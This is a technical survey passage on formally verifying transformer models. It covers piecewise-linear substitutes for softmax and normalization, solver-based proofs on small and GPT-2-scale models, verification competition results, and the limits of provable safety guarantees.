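The set of keys with positive weight, called the support, does the work of an activation pattern. Three scores have seven possible supports, which fall into three types:

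| Keys with positive weight | Condition | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| key 1 | s₁ is at least 1 above both other scores | 1, 0, 0 |
| keys 1 and 2 | s₁ and s₂ differ by less than 1, and s₃ ≤ (s₁ + s₂ − 1)/2 | (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, (1 + s₂ − s₁)/2, 0 |
| all three | every score is above m − 1/3, where m is their average | s₁ − m + 1/3, s₂ − m + 1/3, s₃ − m + 1/3 |

The remaining four cases are the same with the keys swapped. Every condition is a linear inequality in the scores, and in each case every weight is an affine function of the scores, so sparsemax is piecewise linear. For K keys there are $2^K - 1$ supports, which is about a million for 20 keys.

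A verifier can often rule out most of these supports, because sparsemax gives no weight to any key whose score is at least 1 below the highest. If the highest score beats every other by a margin of at least 1, sparsemax puts all the weight on that key, however many keys there are. With softmax and 1,000 keys, a margin of 11.5 can still leave about 1 percent of the weight on the other keys.

### Replacing or removing normalization

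The simplest substitute for normalization subtracts the mean but skips the division, which leaves an affine map. The models in the BuFFeT experiments used this version. Neither this change nor removing normalization altogether reduced accuracy in the small transformers that Liao and colleagues trained. In larger models, the division helps keep vectors from growing out of control during training.

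Somani tried several piecewise linear substitutes in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Three failed during training. A fourth, which limited each entry separately, trained but predicted poorly. The best substitute, Signed L1 BandNorm, controls the total size of the entries. It subtracts the mean, separates the positive entries from the negative ones, and keeps the sum of each group within a fixed range.

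For example, suppose the upper limit for each group is 2 and the vector is (5, 1, 0). Subtracting the mean gives (3, −1, −2), so the positive and negative groups each have a total size of 3. BandNorm shrinks the 3 to 2, then subtracts 0.5 from the size of each negative entry, using a threshold like the one in sparsemax. This gives (2, −0.5, −1.5), to which BandNorm applies its learned factors. Each step has finitely many affine cases.

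It may be better to train with normalization and remove it afterward. Somani cites Luca Baroni and colleagues, who removed every normalization layer from GPT-2 models with some further training. For the largest model, the loss rose by only about 0.03. The revised version of Somani's paper uses the same idea, gradually replacing the measured standard deviations with fixed constants over 5,000 steps of further training. The constants range from about 0.03 in early layers to 0.3 near the output. Dividing by a constant is linear, so the neighbouring weights can absorb it. The replacement raised the loss by 0.0087.

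### The products remain

Even with LeakyReLU, sparsemax and no normalization, a transformer still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. For two tokens represented by the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, with every weight matrix equal to 1, the first token's scores are $x_1^2$ and $x_1 x_2$. When both keys receive weight, the attention output is

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{x_1 (x_1 - x_2)^2}{2}.$$

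This is a cubic polynomial, as in attention with ReLU in place of softmax. The case applies when $x_1(x_1 - x_2)$ lies between −1 and 1, so the path condition is quadratic and its boundaries are curved.

The substitutions do settle decidability. For a fixed number of tokens and rational weights, polynomial equations and inequalities describe the whole model, so Tarski's original algorithm can answer any query about it without Schanuel's conjecture. Ordinary normalization could also stay, since polynomials can describe it too. But the algorithm is far too slow for models of any useful size.

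Liao and colleagues used a more practical exact method, mixed-integer quadratic programming. It uses 0-or-1 variables to sort the scores and mark which keys belong to the support, and quadratic constraints to represent the products. The commercial solver Gurobi then looks for the smallest input change that alters the model's answer.

Their transformer predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane, from ten time steps with 14 measurements each. It had one layer with two heads of size four, and eight hidden units in its feed-forward part. Only the last time step could change, but the program still had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic ones and 2,500 zero-or-one variables. Solving it took 2,367 seconds on average over five inputs, with a limit of one hour per attempt. Tighter bounds on the sparsemax weights, and a search that moved outward from the original input in steps,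 reduced the average to 223 seconds.

Sparsemax did not make the model less accurate. With linear normalization, the sparsemax version classified 98.3 percent of cases correctly and the softmax version 98.0 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for a ReLU network of similar size. But the transformer was not more robust than the ReLU network. On 60 inputs, it tolerated larger changes than the ReLU network in 26 cases and smaller ones in 32. A second test used five networks of each kind and 20 inputs for each network. The ReLU networks withstood every change of size up to 0.01 in all 100 cases, and the transformers did so in only 69. Because the comparison is exact, loose bounds cannot explain the difference, but it covers only one task and very small networks.

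### Verifiable Transformers

Somani combines sparsemax, LeakyReLU and BandNorm in one architecture and proves properties of circuits instead of whole models. A circuit here is a small set of connections between a model's components that can perform one task with all other connections set to zero.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, trained a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens on two tasks. One was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other was to close a bracket with the matching type. Each task had 128 possible inputs. The circuit for quotation marks had three connections and the one for brackets had six. For both circuits, a constraint solver proved four properties:

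1. The circuit chooses the correct one of two closing tokens on every input.
2. Changing irrelevant tokens does not change its choice.
3. Removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one input.
4. The choice stays the same when every coordinate of the final vector moves by up to a small amount ε.

Somani acknowledges that running the 128 inputs would settle the first property. The next two also concern a finite list of inputs, so a simple program could check them by enumeration. Only the fourth covers infinitely many cases and therefore needs a proof, but the change it considers occurs after the last attention layer, where only normalization and the output matrix remain. The verifier first confirms that BandNorm stays on one affine branch throughout the allowed range, and otherwise returns "unknown". None of the four proofs had to handle continuously varying queries and keys,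 which are what make attention hard.

Even a single branch boundary can block this method. The revised paper describes a retrained BandNorm model in which half of each task's inputs lay close to a branch boundary. A search found no change that altered the model's choice, but the verifier could not complete the proof. The verifier succeeded on a comparable model without normalization.

When a circuit contains operations that are too hard to encode, Somani fits a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to the circuit's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. The solver then checks whether a short program agrees with the surrogate. It proved that one does for a bracket-counting circuit. For a quotation-mark circuit, the proposed program had matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation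 mark, for which the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

A proof about a surrogate applies to the circuit only where the two agree. Anyone who has confirmed that agreement by trying every input could also have run the program directly on those inputs. The surrogate is more useful when the solver has to reason about changes that can't all be listed.

### What was proved at GPT-2 scale

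Somani also trained models of GPT-2 small's size on web text, to measure what each substitution costs. Lower numbers are better for both loss and perplexity, another measure of prediction error:

| Model | Loss on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 3.134 | 52.98 |
| Sparsemax only | 3.197 | 55.72 |
| BandNorm only | 3.318 | 61.89 |
| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.330 | 62.11 |

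BandNorm causes most of the loss in quality. Once it is in place, adding sparsemax and LeakyReLU raises the loss by only 0.012.

These results show that such a model can be trained. The May version proved nothing about any model of this size, because the solver could not handle the products, the many branches and the width of the layers.

The revised version, from July 2026, does contain a proof at GPT-2 scale, but the proof is about a model that Somani rebuilt for the purpose. The rebuilt model has no normalization, and a short symbolic program replaces the part of attention that selects the tokens relevant to a quotation mark. The program selects tokens by their identity and position instead of multiplying queries by keys. Somani then adjusted only the value and output matrices attached to the program. In earlier experiments on small models, less restricted training had sometimes moved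 the task to other heads, leaving the installed program irrelevant.

The proof covers a circuit with three connections and 1,280 fixed prompts. For each prompt, the verifier computes the circuit in exact fractions and uses the sign of each LeakyReLU's input to select its affine piece. It therefore follows one path per prompt, and all 1,280 together take about 67 seconds. Without normalization at the end, the fourth property reduces to a formula. If the correct token leads by m, and $w_j$ are the differences between the two tokens' output weights, the choice is safe as long as

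$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| < m.$$

The result does not cover the original GPT-2, other prompts, or the rest of the rebuilt model's vocabulary. An earlier attempt included a final test on reserved prompts, and the quotation-mark circuit got one of them wrong. Somani does not claim that the later circuit works on unseen prompts.

### Transformers trained as programs

Somani's installed program avoids the product of queries and keys by making attention a discrete rule. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen built whole models this way. They trained transformers whose heads each read a few named variables and attend to a single token. Training uses a smooth approximation of these choices that gradually becomes sharper, and the finished model translates automatically into Python. Most of its variables take a limited set of values, so its attention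 rules become lookups and if-statements that ordinary program-analysis tools can handle. The method worked on small tasks such as sorting short lists and recognizing names in text, which are much simpler than general language modelling.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, by Jiang, Hague and colleagues, starts from the program instead of the network. The programs are written in C-RASP, a simple language that describes computations transformers can perform. They count the earlier tokens that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can test whether brackets of one type are balanced by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

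Jiang and colleagues verify these programs by connecting them to Lustre, a language for software that processes a stream of data one step at a time. Existing Lustre tools can prove that a property holds after every step, so a proof can cover inputs of any length. They also learn C-RASP programs from examples by local search, which makes small changes to a candidate program and keeps those that help. The proofs apply to the learned program, so extending one to a trained softmax transformer would require a separate proof that the program and the transformer always agree. Softmax can imitate exact choices on long inputs only under special conditions on its weights or temperature.

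## How far do proofs about language models reach today?

Verifiers can handle complete transformers with thousands to millions of parameters, but the largest Nemotron 3 model has 550 billion. Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. Most results about larger models concern a single component or rely on an estimated error instead of a proven one.

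### The largest transformers with proofs

For a complete model, the property is usually that small changes to the input leave the answer the same:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Activation | Inputs covered | Property | Simplification or gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (Shi and colleagues) | about 70,000 | 2 | ReLU | each colour value within 1/255 | same label | batch normalization | 2024 |
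| BERT-tiny (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.4 million | 2 | GELU | every coordinate within 0.002 | same label | estimated error term | September 2026 |
| TinyBERT (BuFFeT) | about 14.5 million | 4 | ReLU | one word's vector within a given distance | same label | one word at a time | 2026 |
| GPT-2 small (Zhang and colleagues) | 124 million | 12 | GELU | every coordinate within 0.002 | same next token | estimated error term | September 2026 |

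The vision transformer is easier to verify because it uses batch normalization, which, unlike layer normalization, divides by constants once training is over. The largest strict proofs in the table are for TinyBERT and come from *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

The GPT-2 result covers 50 prompts of eight tokens each. For 45 of them, the method showed that the predicted token stays ranked above the other 19 of the model's top 20 tokens. The method uses a much cruder bound for the remaining 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary, and it succeeded for only 20 prompts when those were included.

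Zhang and colleagues call these results sound, but the results depend on the same kind of sampled error estimate as the second-layer results for GPT-2. For the complete model, the method doubles the estimate. In a four-layer test model, the provable error limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. Attacks found no violation in 450 tests, so the results may well be right, but a strict proof would have to use the larger limit.

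Results about parts of a model reach further:

| Model | Parameters | Part covered | Property | Simplification or gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Ataei) | 124 million | one attention head | limit on the head's output | at most 13 keys | November 2026 |
| GPT-2 small (Zhang and colleagues) | 124 million | first attention layer | same top key | short prompts | September 2026 |
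| Rebuilt model of GPT-2's size (Somani) | about 124 million | circuit with three connections | correct quotation mark | 1,280 fixed prompts, no normalization | July 2026 |
| GPT-2 medium (Zhang and colleagues) | 355 million | second attention layer | same top key | estimated error term | September 2026 |
| GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B (Ladner and Althoff) | 124 million to 2 billion | one layer at a time | limit on the error of a sparse substitute | input sets built from samples | September 2026 |

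The method certified 41.1 percent of cases for GPT-2 medium, and attacks ruled out certifying more than 90.9 percent. Each prompt took about 45 minutes.

Ladner and Althoff study the sparse substitutes that researchers use to interpret language models, such as the one that replaces feed-forward layers in attribution graphs. They run the feed-forward layer and its substitute side by side and use a verifier to find the largest possible difference between their outputs. They also check sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a short list of features and then reconstruct the state. That check compares the autoencoder's output with its input, so it doesn't involve the model's layers.

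Ladner and Althoff run paraphrases of a sentence through the model and enclose the resulting states at each layer in a set. The bound holds everywhere in that set, but they don't prove that every paraphrase's states fall inside it.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on the same problems with a time limit. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN finished first of seven ranked tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, in a field of thirteen.

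*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in the main track with 2,344 points and Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and the rest with counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 3,108.

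The transformers in the competition remain small. One benchmark consists of two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, three heads per layer, and two or three layers. They classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60 percent accuracy. The models are shallow and narrow by design, and they use batch normalization in place of layer normalization.

Parameter count alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, made of convolutions, ReLUs and maxima, but some of the tasks for it change only one pixel. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with a vision transformer, but only five input numbers can vary.

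The safeNLP benchmark includes language tasks such as recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, which is the input to a ReLU classifier with about 4,000 parameters. Competitors verify only the classifier, so the proofs don't cover the language model. *ZonoGPT* (2026), a preprint from NeuralSAT's developers, proposes a verification method for GPT models.

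A verifier's answer is also only as reliable as its code. The 2026 organizers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for another tool called nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### The cost of bounding one operation at a time

Most of these verifiers bound each nonlinear operation separately. Ataei shows that the resulting overall bound can be looser than necessary, because it adds up the worst case of every operation even when no single input produces all of those worst cases together.

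The variance inside layer normalization is a simple example. Suppose a vector has d entries and can move a distance ρ in any direction. Let $t_i$ be the change in entry i minus the average change over all entries. The variance then changes by a linear part, which linear bounds represent exactly, plus the curved part

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} t_i^2.$$

Subtracting the average never makes a vector longer, so the squares add up to at most ρ². A change of length ρ whose entries average zero reaches this limit, so the true maximum of the curved part is ρ²/d.

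Now bound each square with its own line. A change aimed mainly at entry i can bring $t_i$ to any value between −w and w, where $w^2 = \rho^2(1 - 1/d)$. The line must be at least w² high at both ends of this range. Its height in the middle is the average of its heights at the ends, so it is also at least w² at $t_i = 0$. If the vector doesn't move, every $t_i$ is zero, and the d lines together still give at least

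$$\frac{1}{d}\cdot d\,w^2 = \frac{d-1}{d}\,\rho^2.$$

This is d − 1 times the true maximum, or 767 times for GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries. Each line allows for a change that puts almost the whole distance into one entry, and no change can do that for all 768 entries at once. Adjusting the slopes doesn't help, because the argument works for every line.

The factor applies only to the curved part, so the bound on the whole variance can be much tighter than the factor suggests. The loss also depends on how the curvature is spread. If all operations curve along the same direction of the input, their worst cases coincide, and adding them doesn't loosen the bound. When each operation has one input, constant curvature and the same sign, the overestimate is at least the total curvature over all directions divided by the largest curvature in any one direction.

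Ataei calculated how much bounding each operation separately should overestimate the effect of curvature in 132 cases in GPT-2 small. In each case, one token entering a block could move by 0.05 to 0.2 percent of its length, and the effect was how far the curved part of that block's computation could then shift what a head in the next block reads. The median calculated overestimate was a factor of 140, and the range was 33 to 722. The spread of curvature over many directions accounts for a factor of about 11. The remaining factor of about 14 arises because separate bounds ignore cancellation between positive and negative terms, and because the two quantities multiplied in a product respond to different directions.

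These factors are predictions. For changes of up to 0.1 percent, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum, so they were typically more than a hundred times too high. The activation function and the products of attention weights and values contributed most of the predicted sum.

### Why precision falls with depth

A verifier that works through a model block by block uses the estimated range of each block's outputs to estimate the range for the next block. The uncertainty added by curvature grows with the square of the range, so an overestimate in one block causes a larger one in the next.

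An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the range has width w and each block adds 0.01w² to it. A verifier that overestimates this increase by a factor of 140 adds 1.4w² instead.

| Starting width | True width after 12 blocks | Verifier's width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0055 after 12 blocks |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | about 70 after 4 blocks |

The same verifier is nearly exact for the small range and useless for the large one. Real blocks behave less uniformly, but the example may explain why proofs about deep models tend to cover only tiny changes.

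Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their four-layer test model. When they carried the set of possible states forward one layer at a time, they could certify nothing in the last two layers. When they linearized all the earlier layers together as one function, the certified share stayed within 7.5 percentage points of the upper limit set by attacks. This avoids adding up an error for every layer, but it requires a limit on the error of the whole linearization, which they estimated from samples.

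Ladner and Althoff instead propose choosing a box of allowed states before every block and proving that each block sends its box into the next one. These separate proofs would then combine into a proof about the whole model. They haven't achieved this yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box for which they had a good bound was about five times too small to contain the previous block's possible outputs. Enlarging the box would loosen the bound, so they suggest retraining individual blocks to produce narrower ranges of outputs.

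### From embeddings to sentences

Even a perfect bound may be useful to few users, because a user can change the words of a prompt but cannot usually move a token's vector by a small distance. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate cover only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token. A set of that size contains only the original sentence, and running the model once gives the answer for it.

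A set that includes real alternatives has to be much larger. For BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues enclosed five paraphrases of equal length in one set, which was up to 3,500 times as wide as the small one. They could certify that both heads in the first layer kept their top keys on the small set, but on the larger set the certified share fell to between 43 and 57 percent for one head and between 0 and 57 percent for the other.

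Ladner and Althoff describe a similar set for synonyms, which encloses the vectors of each word's synonyms. It covers every combination of synonyms without listing them, but it also contains points between the vectors that correspond to no word. A violation at such a point would prevent the proof even if every real sentence were safe.

Sometimes the property is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym from a standard dictionary, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21 percent of cases. No verifier, however precise, can prove stability in those cases. Not every change is a mistake, because dictionary synonyms often differ in meaning.

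For short lists of alternatives, nobody needs to bound anything. Suppose each of 20 words has nine possible substitutes:

| Words that may change at once | Sentences to run |
|---|---|
| at most 1 | 181 |
| at most 2 | 15,571 |
| at most 3 | 846,631 |
| all 20 | 10²⁰ |

Running the model on the first few hundred thousand sentences is practical, and it settles the question for any activation function and any kind of normalization. It also tests the program that will be used, including its rounding. Proofs become necessary when there are too many combinations to run, as in the last row.

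### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a model works can also reduce the number of cases a proof has to check. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, each with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, to return the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists.

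A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most. A proof that uses this fact can group the lists by their largest number, second-largest number and last number, since the last position supplies the query. There are at most 64³ groups, or about 262,000. For each group, the proof shows that even the least favourable remaining numbers leave enough attention on the largest number.

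Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the model better gave tighter bounds. But the weights contained small irregularities that no explanation covered. A short proof has to assume the worst about each one, and these worst cases add up, as they do when a verifier bounds one operation at a time. The researchers saw this as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

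Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to feed-forward layers in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. Their models add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. They showed that the sum over the ReLU layer's neurons approximates an integral with a known value. This let them bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to its number of parameters, without listing its activation patterns or execution paths.

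Later work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, has mostly moved from explaining whole small models to checking limited claims about larger ones. In GPT-2, the sparse substitutes that Ladner and Althoff checked differed more from the model in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors in those layers, so loose bounds can't be the only cause.

Ladner and Althoff also retrained a sparse autoencoder on sets of inputs instead of single inputs, which reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90 percent. But only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the input changed. They suspect that GPT-2 itself is unstable, in which case a faithful interpretation should change too.

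### Will guarantees reach large models?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that advanced AI will soon make it feasible to build powerful systems that provably meet human requirements. Their case relies on the fact that a small program can mechanically check each step of a proof, even though finding the proof may take enormous effort. People could therefore rely on a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as they trusted the checker and made sure that the proved statement was the one they wanted.

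Developers could also choose models that are easier to verify. A verifier today usually has to work with whatever weights training produced, but the retrained autoencoder shows that training can tighten a bound considerably. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that test questions often leak into training data, so a high benchmark score may partly measure memorization, which gives developers another reason to try models that are easier to verify.

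AI has already made verifiers faster to build. Vibecheck reached 97 percent of the winner's score after two months of work, while other tools have taken years to develop. It mostly combines known techniques, so it is evidence of faster engineering more than of a new way to bound transformers. Ladner and Althoff used AI to translate the proofs behind their method into the language of the proof checker Lean. This guards against mistakes in the theorems, but not against errors in the program that computes the bounds.

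Even if AI makes proofs easier to find, short ones may not exist. Translating the maximum-cut problem into an attention head shows that some true bounds on a single head have no proof of polynomial length, unless a conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP is false. A trained model may have more structure than these worst-case heads. The compact proofs suggest that AI could help most by discovering that structure, which has so far taken researchers a great deal of work for each small model.

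The strongest objection is that a verifier needs an exact property to prove, and nobody has a formula for a harmful or dishonest answer. A developer could let a second network decide which answers are harmful, but the proof would then rely on that network's judgments, including its mistakes. Andrew Dickson argued more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and don't establish whether those symbols describe the physical world correctly. Faster computers and better proof search don't remove this problem. It is less serious for narrow properties that programmers can define exactly, such as a model never producing a certain string.

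*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, a bound on the probability of rare unsafe outputs rather than a proof that they can't occur. In the simplest version of such a bound, a tester who draws 3,000 random prompts and sees no failures can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or activation functions. But it holds only for prompts drawn the same way, and an attacker can search for prompts that random testing is unlikely to include.
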